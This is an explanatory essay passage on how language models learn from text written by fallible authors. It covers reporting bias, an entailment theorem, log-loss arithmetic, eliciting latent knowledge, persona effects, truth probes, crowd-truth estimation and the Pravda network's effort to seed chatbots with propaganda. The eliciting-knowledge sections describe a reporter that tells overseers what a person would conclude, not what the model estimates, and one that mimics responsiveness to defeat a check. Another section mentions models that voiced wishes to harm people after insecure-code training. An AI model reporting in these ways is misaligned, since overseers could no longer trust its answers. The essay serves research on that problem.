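Gordon and Van Durme offered two explanations. One is Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. The other is that people prefer to write about what interests them. Neither involves an error or a lie. Every sentence about a plane crash might be true, and a reader who used the number of sentences to estimate the number of crashes would still be badly misled. The loss occurs entirely at the last link of the chain, since everybody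 may believe a fact correctly and still have no reason to write it down.

News coverage is still just as lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths and 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of the *New York Times* coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of the deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but made very similar choices about which deaths to cover, so reading all three would do little to correct the imbalance.

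Training on these newspapers need not teach a model that terrorism kills more people than heart disease. The corpus probably also contains mortality tables, in which someone recorded the frequencies themselves, and one table is better evidence than any number of headlines. Facts that no one tabulates because they are too obvious or too dull are a harder problem.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for such gaps in the captions used to train models to connect images with words. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind a field. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, the researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe where one object is relative to another, 0.1% mention what is absent, and 0.2% place the scene before or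 after some event. They then tested OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION captions alone, on whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. Five models of different sizes scored between 26% and 31%, when guessing would give 25%. The larger models did no better, and more training data didn't help either.

Kamath and colleagues found that people could describe these things but seldom did unless asked. They paid people to write captions for 100 photographs. With the instructions from an older captioning project, 2% of the captions said what was absent and 2% placed the scene in time. With instructions that asked for such details, the figures were 52% and 44%. The older project had told its captioners not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, which helps explain the low figure for time. But with two newer sets of instructions, which asked for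 counts and positions but not timing, only 0% and 1% of the captions placed the scene in time.

The paper's title claims more than its experiments establish. The scaling results come from OpenCLIP models, and the conclusion about much larger models is an extrapolation. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 95% on the same spatial questions, but their makers don't disclose the training data, so it is unclear whether scale or deliberately collected descriptions made the difference. The scaling results do show that a larger set of ordinary captions won't necessarily include what the captioners had no reason to mention.

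### Reading entailments off a corpus

A reader who knows that authors leave out the obvious can also learn from what they omit. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this idea into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. It states that, if authors write in a certain way, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine whether any sentence entails another. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

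In the simplest version, authors pick sentences at random from those they believe. Suppose that a third of authors believe John has no cats, a third believe he has exactly one, and a third believe he has two. They can write only "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and every text consists of two picks, with repeats allowed. Authors who believe he has two cats can choose either of the last two sentences, while the others have only one option. The text "John has two cats. John has two cats." then has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. "John has two cats. John has a cat." also has a probability of 1/12. By the theorem, these probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction, "John has a cat. John has a cat." has a probability of 5/12 and "John has a cat. John has two cats." only 1/12, so "John has a cat" does not entail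 "John has two cats".

Real authors don't pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes authors who try to be informative and brief. The probability that an author with beliefs w writes a text z is proportional to exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z)), where I is the information z gives a listener about w, c is the cost of producing z, and α sets how much the author cares about informing people. Writing $ for the end of a text, x entails y if and only if

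p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Roughly, adding y after x is exactly as pointless as saying y twice.

This result is striking because the model needs only text, but it rests on strong assumptions. Authors must write in line with their beliefs, never be redundant, and imagine a listener who absorbs everything the first time. Every possible state of belief must occur among them. The model must have every probability exactly right, including that of texts like "yy", which hardly anyone writes. Merrill and colleagues estimate that settling entailments between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as many, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21. A later erratum adds that the test can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment.

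Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem yields facts about meaning, not about the world. The hidden state w is what the author believes, so the calculation above comes out the same even if John really has seven cats. The theorem can establish that "The drug cured every patient" entails "The drug cured the first patient", but not whether either sentence is true. Still, it shows that text reflecting only what people believe can determine exactly which sentences entail which, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

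Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailments from other pairs well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better at this too. But the test worked backwards. Sentences that followed from what came before were more likely to appear, where the theory required them to be less likely. (For sentences built around "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.)

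This is probably because people repeat themselves. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, the researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. If writers avoided redundancy, the rate should have been below one in 10,000. Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis. One reviewer, for example, complained about a lemon in his beer and then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Others summed up a review or drew the conclusion of an argument. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the test.

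If their explanation is right, the text did contain the information about entailment, but the formula would have sorted the pairs the wrong way round because it was based on a wrong account of how people write.

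## What next-word training rewards: the written answer or the true one

Steps 3 to 5 of the argument move from the corpus to the model. They claim that training rewards matching what somebody wrote, that the best predictor therefore models authors, and that its outputs are therefore what an author would say. The claim about training follows from arithmetic, which also shows how facts can influence a prediction without ever appearing in the output.

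### The lowest possible penalty

Suppose that authors who have written "The drug" go on to write "works" 70% of the time and "fails" the other 30%. If a model gives "works" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This comes to 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.76 when q is 0.9 and 0.61 when q is 0.7, and no other value does as well as 0.7. The result holds for any number of possible words. If p(u) is how often authors write u, and q(u) is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

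H(p) + Σ p(u) ln [p(u) / q(u)].

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The sum is zero if the model's probabilities equal those of the text, and positive otherwise. Log loss therefore rewards a model for matching the frequencies of words on the page. So the third step is right, except that real networks only approach the lowest possible penalty, because they have a limited number of settings and a finite corpus.

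The text so far, or context, contains clues about who is writing and about how things stand. Writing c for the context, w for the facts and a for the author, the target becomes

p(u | c) = Σ p(w, a | c) p(u | w, a),

where the sum runs over every combination of possible facts and possible authors. The first factor is the probability of a combination, given the context. The second is the probability that this author would write u if those were the facts, so it includes whatever the author tends to get wrong or to hide. (The formula ignores the direct influence of earlier words on later ones, through grammar for example, which doesn't matter here.)

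The copywriter from the previous section writes that the drug works 92% of the time if it does and 68% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose that a trial statistician writes it 95% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The context makes it 60% likely that the copywriter is the author, and other documents make it 30% likely that the drug works. The best probability for "works" is then

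0.6 × (0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.68) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.58.

Training compares only the total with the page, and the 30% is just one input to that total. A model that estimated 50% for the drug and 26% for the copywriter would also get 0.58, so nobody could tell from this prediction which estimate of the drug produced it.

A better estimate of whether the drug works still lowers the penalty, but how much depends on who is writing. Suppose the drug doesn't work, and the network's estimate of the chance that it does is 30% rather than 50%. The better estimate lowers the average penalty from 0.69 to 0.42 when the context shows that the statistician is writing, but only from 0.67 to 0.64 when it shows that the copywriter is. Training on brochures therefore rewards the better estimate about a tenth as much as training on trial reports does.

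The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds however a network arrives at its predictions, even if the network only stores the fact that "works" is common in brochures. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a predictor that does calculate as the formula describes. It fixes what it has observed, computes joint probabilities for what it hasn't, and derives its prediction from those. The authors concede that real networks will be messier and full of shortcuts, but they expect something similar to happen alongside them.

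In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues apply the idea to language models by comparing data collection to a camera. The camera is everything between the world and the corpus, including writers, crawlers and filters. They find it implausible that a highly capable model would represent only the author of a text, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and remote matters only roughly, since extra detail improves prediction less and less. If they are right, the fourth step is true but leaves out the world around the author.

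Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a prompt can give a model only observations, such as the sentence "The drug works", not the fact that it does. In the example above, that sentence raises the probability that the drug works from 30% to 48% and the probability that the copywriter is writing from 60% to 78%.

### Predicting a mistake and making one

Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting an error and making one follows from the formula. A pupil who never carries when adding will write that 27 + 15 = 32, so the best prediction for that pupil's homework is 32. Log loss would penalise a model that put most of its probability on 42, the correct sum, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to what the pupil wrote. The best prediction for the teacher's answer key is 42, and the same network could make both predictions.

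The homework alone wouldn't teach a network to compute the correct sum, though. Adding each column without carrying gives 32, and a network that learned this shortcut could predict the homework without ever doing so. This is a small example of the commenter's objection to Yudkowsky. The correct sum becomes useful only when the corpus also contains answer keys, corrections or shop receipts.

A model can predict some texts better if it keeps track of both the facts and what a character believes on the same page. Suppose that, in a story, a pharmacist secretly swaps a patient's tablets for sugar. The model needs the patient's belief that she is taking the drug to predict what she tells her neighbour about her treatment, but it needs the fact that she isn't to predict the reading at her next check-up. A model that didn't distinguish the belief from the fact would predict one of those sentences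 badly.

The distinction protects the model's internal estimates, not its output. Anyone who has the model continue the pupil's homework still gets 32.

### Two ways of answering a question

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, an accurate predictor has to account for the tampering, but it outputs only a picture of a diamond. To find out what the camera doesn't show, the designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in words. People label cases simple enough for them to be confident about what happened, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers.

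The reporter can match them in two ways. It can be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own estimate into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the blood-pressure drug works, a direct translator would give the 30% from inside the sum, while a human simulator would answer like a person who had read the available pages.

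Labels from people can't favour the translator over the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 30 of them wrong, all because they trusted the same brochure. A simulator that gives each label a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.01 per question. A translator that is equally confident of the truth has an average loss of 0.15, almost fifteen times as much, because it gives each of the 30 wrong labels a probability of only 0.01. The simulator has this advantage only if the mistakes follow a pattern, because neither reporter can predict random ones.

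If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so training penalizes them equally. They differ only later, on questions too hard for people to label. Which reporter training produces therefore depends on which is easier to find, and Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that this will be the translator.

One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Center's counterexample is a human simulator that could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without reporting what that state represents.

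Further training for chat assistants raises a similar problem, because people choose which responses it rewards. If most of those people believe the brochure, the training rewards "yes" even when the model's internal estimate is 30%. So whether a model completes documents or answers questions, the fifth step depends on whether anything in the training favours reporting the estimate over imitating the people who judge the answers.

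### Signs that models work out who is writing

The formula implies that a good predictor should infer the author from the text, and some current models do this surprisingly well. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, written by 3,342 reviewers whose names had never become public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

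Knowing who works on which topic explains only part of this. Given only five keywords for each of 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named two researchers likely to work on the problem, and one of them was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author 76% of the time. It also correctly attributed 92% of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of the texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar.

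These results show what chat models can do when asked for a name, often after some reasoning, so they don't establish that a network identifies the author whenever it predicts a word. Better evidence for that comes from training a model on one narrow habit and seeing what else changes.

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to give nineteenth-century answers on other subjects. It stated, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such results by proposing that training on a reply strengthens whichever characters would be likely to give it. Very few modern writers use the old names, so each example is strong evidence for a nineteenth-century author. Suppose that the odds against such an author start at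 100,000 to one, and that a nineteenth-century author uses an old name 80% of the time while a modern author does so 1% of the time. Each old name then multiplies the odds in favor of a nineteenth-century author by 80. If each name counts as separate evidence, three of them make a nineteenth-century author 84% likely.

Marks and colleagues also discuss models that learned to write insecure code and then, in unrelated conversations, produced statements about wanting to harm people. The broader effect went away when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. Someone who supplies insecure code on request may just be helpful, while someone who slips it in unasked is probably careless or malicious. The difference in results is hard to explain if the models learned only the wording of the replies.

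The inference doesn't always happen. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a 110-million-parameter model that was trained further on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Its style changed, but the share of its continuations that stated the old theory fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. This shows that a model can learn a period's style without its beliefs. The model was small and its output unstable, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

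Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether models pick up beliefs that an author leaves unstated. They had GPT-4o write brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who holds one of the three opposite beliefs. Each of the six beliefs had about 343 reactions to the same situations, and almost none of the reactions named the belief. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

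Afterwards they gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with one reply per belief for each item. They analysed 60 items on topics the training prompts hadn't covered, such as how the person copes or explains events. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect.

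The training also affected answers to factual questions. In models from three families, the researchers compared versions trained on "incapable" reactions with versions trained on "capable" ones. When they had to answer, both versions got about as many questions right. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly. The models contained the answers, but the author they had learned to imitate influenced whether they gave them.

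Attributing the same reactions to someone else weakened the effect, but more than half of it remained. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.0 percentage points to 16.5 when the researchers presented the reactions as the thoughts of somebody called Sam, and to 11.2 when they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet.

Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses. One of their checks suggests that this pattern was less like a person's than the main result implies. They subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt from its score after the actual situation. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. Much of what the models had learned may therefore be a preference for certain kinds of reply, whatever the situation. The training sets were also artificial, because all the replies in each set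 expressed the same belief, whereas a web corpus mixes the writing of millions of authors.

### Looking for a separate estimate of the truth

None of this settles whether a model also has its own estimate of the facts. In 2021, TruthfulQA tested models on questions that many people get wrong. It called the popular wrong answers imitative falsehoods, because training a model to match text encourages it to give them. Larger models were generally less truthful on the test than smaller ones, as one would expect if better prediction meant better imitation. But this result is evidence only about the models' output, which changed a great deal with the Professor Smith prompt.

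Researchers have therefore looked inside the network with probes, simple classifiers fitted to its internal activity. Two studies from 2023 show the method's promise and its main difficulty. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could often recover the correct answer from the network's middle layers even when the model wrote the wrong one. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues examined methods that search for a truth-like signal without labels. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, these methods could detect Alice's opinion instead of the right answer, which shows that a signal can separate statements neatly and still represent somebody's opinion.

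In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a truth signal in models playing historical characters. They used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, with ten historical figures and five general types from the same eras. For each character, they compared 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One statement that Darwin would probably have believed was that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance once thought to fill space. They fitted probes to 800 true and 800 false statements of other kinds, and scaled the results so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

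When the researchers trained the models on 300 in-character answers per character, Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. They also had the model assert one of these beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It maintained the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role.

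Deeper training had larger effects. One method trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. Llama trained this way defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. Scores rose most in models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice. In the Llama version, scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Prompting a model to write as a particular author seems to change the internal signal little, but training can change it along with the output.

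Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of whether the model represents it as true. After the lighter training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on Llama, about halfway between false and true. That would make sense if the probe partly reflected how often people had written such things, since many old books assert them. But the truth probe wasn't just measuring the character's opinions. The researchers fitted a second probe to distinguish what a character would believe from what the character would reject, and its direction in the network's activity was almost unrelated to the truth probe's.

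Probabilities offer a way to look for the estimate without opening up the network. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how likely a model was to produce a statement after an introduction that called for a factual statement, and again after one that called for a non-factual statement. Their score is the difference

log q(statement | factual) − log q(statement | non-factual).

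If a statement is three times as likely after the factual introduction, and true and false statements are equally common, then by Bayes' rule it is 75% likely to be true. The subtraction is useful because a statement's probability also depends on things like how common its words are, which affect both terms and so mostly cancel. In the formula for p(u | c), the two introductions imply different authors, and the comparison brings out the part of the prediction that depends on w.

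The researchers tried this on twelve pairs of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version of it with further training. The test set had 48,680 short statements in eight languages. The score ranked a random true statement above a random false one 69% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Either introduction alone gave 60% to 63%. In English the score reached 78%, but ranking the statements by their probability, with no introduction, already gave about 73%. Most of the English signal therefore came from true statements being more likely text.

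The score did worse on models that had been trained further and used a chat format (65%) than on base models without one (74%). This is a reason not to assume that assistants express more of what the underlying network represents.

The score was right only 58% of the time in Hindi and 60% in Thai, though the statements were translations of the same originals. A single estimate of the facts, equally available in every language, should have been about as accurate in all of them. Srey and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make its scores for Hindi statements match its scores for the English versions, without any labels showing which statements were true. Its accuracy on Hindi statements outside the training set rose from 57% to 71%. The model seems to have contained information that its Hindi scores didn't reflect, although the researchers ran this experiment only on small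 models, with short and simple claims.

The labels in both 2026 studies came from present-day knowledge. Darwin's beliefs were labelled false if today's experts reject them, and people today also decided which of the multilingual statements counted as true. A network that represented only what a well-informed modern author would write could therefore have produced the same results. This is the human simulator again, with an expert in place of an ordinary labeller. To tell expert opinion from the facts, an experimenter needs statements that nearly all informed authors got wrong, such as the belief about points in the plane that mathematicians held until May 2026. In a model trained before then, a probe for expert opinion should score that belief as true, while a probe for the fact should score it as false, but only if the writings of people who believed it contained enough information to show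 that it was false.

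## When many fallible authors together reveal the facts

No network can infer a fact that its training text leaves open. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would settle its value, and whether the facts behind a corpus are identifiable doesn't depend on which network is trained on it. The author whose sentence about the blood-pressure drug is true 74% of the time leaves a lot of doubt, but several such authors together may leave very little if they make their mistakes independently.

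### Counting authors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries that applies equally to authors. It assumes that each author is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and that one author's mistake makes another's no more likely. Larger majorities of such authors are then more reliable, and the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the crowd grows. For eleven authors who are each right 74% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

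Σ C(11, k) × 0.74^k × 0.26^(11−k) = 0.96,

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k authors out of eleven. Three authors would manage 83%. Authors who are usually wrong make a crowd worse. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and adding more authors lowers the figure further.

If all eleven authors copied one source that is right 74% of the time, the majority is also right 74% of the time. The same is true if only six copied it, because they outvote the other five however careful those five are.

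Real crowds mostly fall between these extremes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. Suppose all the authors rely on the same published trial, and one trial in ten is misleading. Each author is right 80% of the time after a sound trial and 20% after a misleading one. The average is 74%, as before, but now the authors tend to be wrong together. Their mistakes are independent if we hold the quality of the trial fixed, but then we can't assume that they are usually right, because the trial may be misleading. The majority of eleven authors is right 89% of the time, and adding more authors can't raise that above 90%.

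A simple count also gives a trial statistician and a careless blogger one vote each. Bonald and Combes (2016) prove in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that the best rule gives an author who is right with probability p a weight of ln[p / (1 − p)], if authors err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A statistician who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and a blogger who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes eight such bloggers to outvote the statistician. The reader needs to know p to use this rule, but a reader who already had the right answers to check authors against would have little need to consult them.

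### Estimating the truth and the authors together

This problem arises in medical records, where several people may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model treats the true answer as a hidden variable, an unobserved quantity that explains what people do observe. It assumes that, for each possible true answer, each observer has a fixed chance of giving each response.

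The estimation starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority answer to each question, and calculates how often each observer disagrees with it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Agreement between authors contains information about their accuracy, so this only looks circular. Suppose a statistician, a doctor and a journalist have each written about thousands of drugs, half of which work. They are right 95%, 80% and 70% of the time, but a reader doesn't know that and can see only how often they agree: the statistician and the doctor on 77% of the drugs, the statistician and the journalist on 68%, and the doctor and the journalist on 62%.

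Bonald and Combes define an author's reliability as θ = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Let C be the share of drugs on which two authors agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the authors err independently, C is the product of their reliabilities, and the reader can solve for each one. For the statistician,

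θ² = C(statistician, doctor) × C(statistician, journalist) / C(doctor, journalist) = 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81.

So θ is 0.9, which means she is right 95% of the time. The same calculation recovers the other two figures without anyone looking up whether any of the drugs work.

It takes three informative authors to do this. If the reader had only the statistician and the doctor, an agreement rate of 77% would fit their true accuracy rates, but also an infallible statistician and a doctor who is right 77% of the time.

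Even with three authors, the reader can't tell whether θ is 0.9 or −0.9, since both have the same square. Authors who are right 5%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. Either group could have written the same texts, but every drug that works in one case would fail in the other. The reader has to assume something to choose between the two cases. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual assumptions: that every author does at least as well as chance, that the authors do so on average, or just that one particular author does.

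Bonald and Combes assume that authors are equally accurate whichever answer is true, but copywriters aren't. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) covers authors who lean towards one answer. Each author then has two unknown accuracy rates, one for drugs that work and one for drugs that don't. Three authors have six unknown rates, and the share of drugs that work is a seventh unknown. The three authors can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies add up to one, so the reader has seven independent numbers. With two authors, there would be five unknowns and only three numbers. Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, but Allman and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal to show that there nearly always is one. The exceptions are special cases, such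 as an author who writes the same thing whatever the truth is. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two groups of drugs works, so the tie between "most are right" and "most are wrong" remains.

All of this requires the authors' mistakes to be independent once the truth is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model, which it describes as a simplification of reality that has still been very useful.

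### Authors who all lean the same way

Authors can share a bias and still make their mistakes independently. Suppose authors write "it works" 90% of the time when a drug works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because reviewers generally like good news. Most authors in a large crowd will then say "it works" about every drug.

A reader who knows the two rates can still tell the drugs apart, because about 90 authors in 100 will praise a good drug and only about 60 will praise a useless one. With fewer authors the answer takes some arithmetic. If eight out of eleven write that a drug works, and it was as likely to work as not beforehand, the odds that it works are

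(0.9 / 0.6)^8 × (0.1 / 0.4)^3 = 0.40,

which is a probability of 29%. The drug probably doesn't work, although nearly three-quarters of the authors say that it does. The three dissenters count for so much because authors like these seldom criticise a drug that works. Over many such drugs, a reader who followed the majority of eleven would be right 62% of the time, and one who used the rates would be right 90% of the time.

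A reader who doesn't know the rates and sees only one drug, which 60% of authors praise, can't tell whether it works. The authors may be biased in the way just described and the drug useless. Or they may be careless, right 60% of the time whether or not a drug works, and the drug good. In both cases each author independently praises the drug with a probability of 60%, so a million more authors writing about it wouldn't help.

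Other drugs would. Careless authors praise good drugs 60% of the time and useless ones 40% of the time, while for biased authors the figures are 90% and 60%. If the reader finds that some drugs get praise from 90% of authors and the rest from 60%, the authors are the biased kind and this drug belongs to the worse group. The inference relies on authors praising drugs that work more often than drugs that don't, and on their habits being the same for every drug. The second condition seems doubtful to me in the world of advertising, where

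 an author may be fair about most drugs and take money from the maker of one.

An error model describes how often authors depart from the facts, and in which direction. The 60% of authors who praise the drug can be evidence for it or against it, depending on the error model.

### Charity towards authors

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson posed a harder version of the reader's problem. An interpreter must work out what a speaker of an unknown language means, without a dictionary. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances, but this depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining. It may also mean that the weather is dry, in which case the speaker is wrong every time.

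Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter chooses meanings that make the speaker right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, wherever plausible. He thought interpretation was impossible without it, because if a speaker seemed wrong about nearly everything, the interpreter would have no reason to attribute those beliefs to the speaker.

The tie in Dawid and Skene's model is a simple case of this problem. Authors who are nearly always wrong about drugs produce the same text as accurate authors who use "works" to mean "fails". The assumption that authors beat chance on average is a quantitative form of Davidson's principle of charity. But Davidson's interpreter can see whether it is raining, while someone who has only the text can't observe the drug's effects. Charity also applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole and allows for mistakes about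 particular things, including mistakes that everyone makes, so it gives no reason to think that mathematicians were right about points in the plane.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. A chess player who keeps finding strong moves may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be consistently terrible at losing. In symbols, if −p is the planner that does with any reward what p does with its opposite, then

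(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second chess player, because the two descriptions are about equally simple, since one is the other with two minus signs added. Some of the simplest descriptions are useless, such as a planner that ignores rewards and just produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that any description people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short of it, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they presumably already share some such assumptions.

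In this analogy, text corresponds to behaviour, the facts to the reward, and the error model to the planner. The two minus signs correspond to reversing every fact and every author's reliability at once. If authors can make any combination of errors, any set of facts fits any corpus, just as any reward fits any behaviour.

The analogy weakens once the authors are independent. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity doesn't shrink. Three independent authors who write about the same drugs leave the reader with only two possibilities, and the reader can choose between them by testing a few of the drugs or finding a trial log in the corpus. Armstrong and Mindermann see no comparable test for preferences, and they compare this problem to Hume's point that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. Their result is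 therefore a good reason to think that a reader needs an error model, but not that the reader can never check it.

### Shared mistakes and copies

Independence is the harder condition to check, because authors who rely on the same source can agree as often as accurate, independent authors would. Imagine three doctors who write about each drug from its brochure, and who each misread one brochure in ten. The brochures are right 60% of the time. Any two of the doctors agree on 82% of the drugs, so the formula for θ implies that each doctor is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 58%. The hidden variable behind their agreement is what the brochures claimed, which a reader who applied the formula would mistake for the truth about the drugs.

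Copying does leave clues. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that sources that share false values are much more likely to depend on each other than sources that share true ones. Suppose two websites give the year a drug first went on sale, each is right 80% of the time, and there are 100 equally likely wrong years. The chance that both give the same wrong year is 0.2 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.0004, if they are independent, and 0.2 if one always copies the other, which is 500 times as high. The chance that both give the right year is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if one copies the other, which is only 1.25 times as high.

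Yes-or-no questions provide weaker evidence of copying because there is only one way to be wrong. A shared wrong answer about whether a drug works is only five times as likely to come from copying as from independent work. It is also hard to know which answers are wrong, so the paper repeatedly estimates the true values, the accuracy of the sources and the copying between them, each in turn. This method can find the copiers in a group that includes enough independent authors, but it can't do much if everyone relied on the same brochure.

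### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has about 150 websites but few independent sources. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it only collects material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

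Even a sceptical reader would be badly misled by treating such sites as separate witnesses. Suppose the reader expects each site to be right only 55% of the time, and all 150 make the same claim. If the sites were independent, the odds in favour of the claim would be (0.55 / 0.45)^150, or about 12 trillion to one, but if they all copied one source, the reader should be only 55% confident.

Whether the network has influenced chatbots is disputed. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for the company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of cases and gave no clear answer in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

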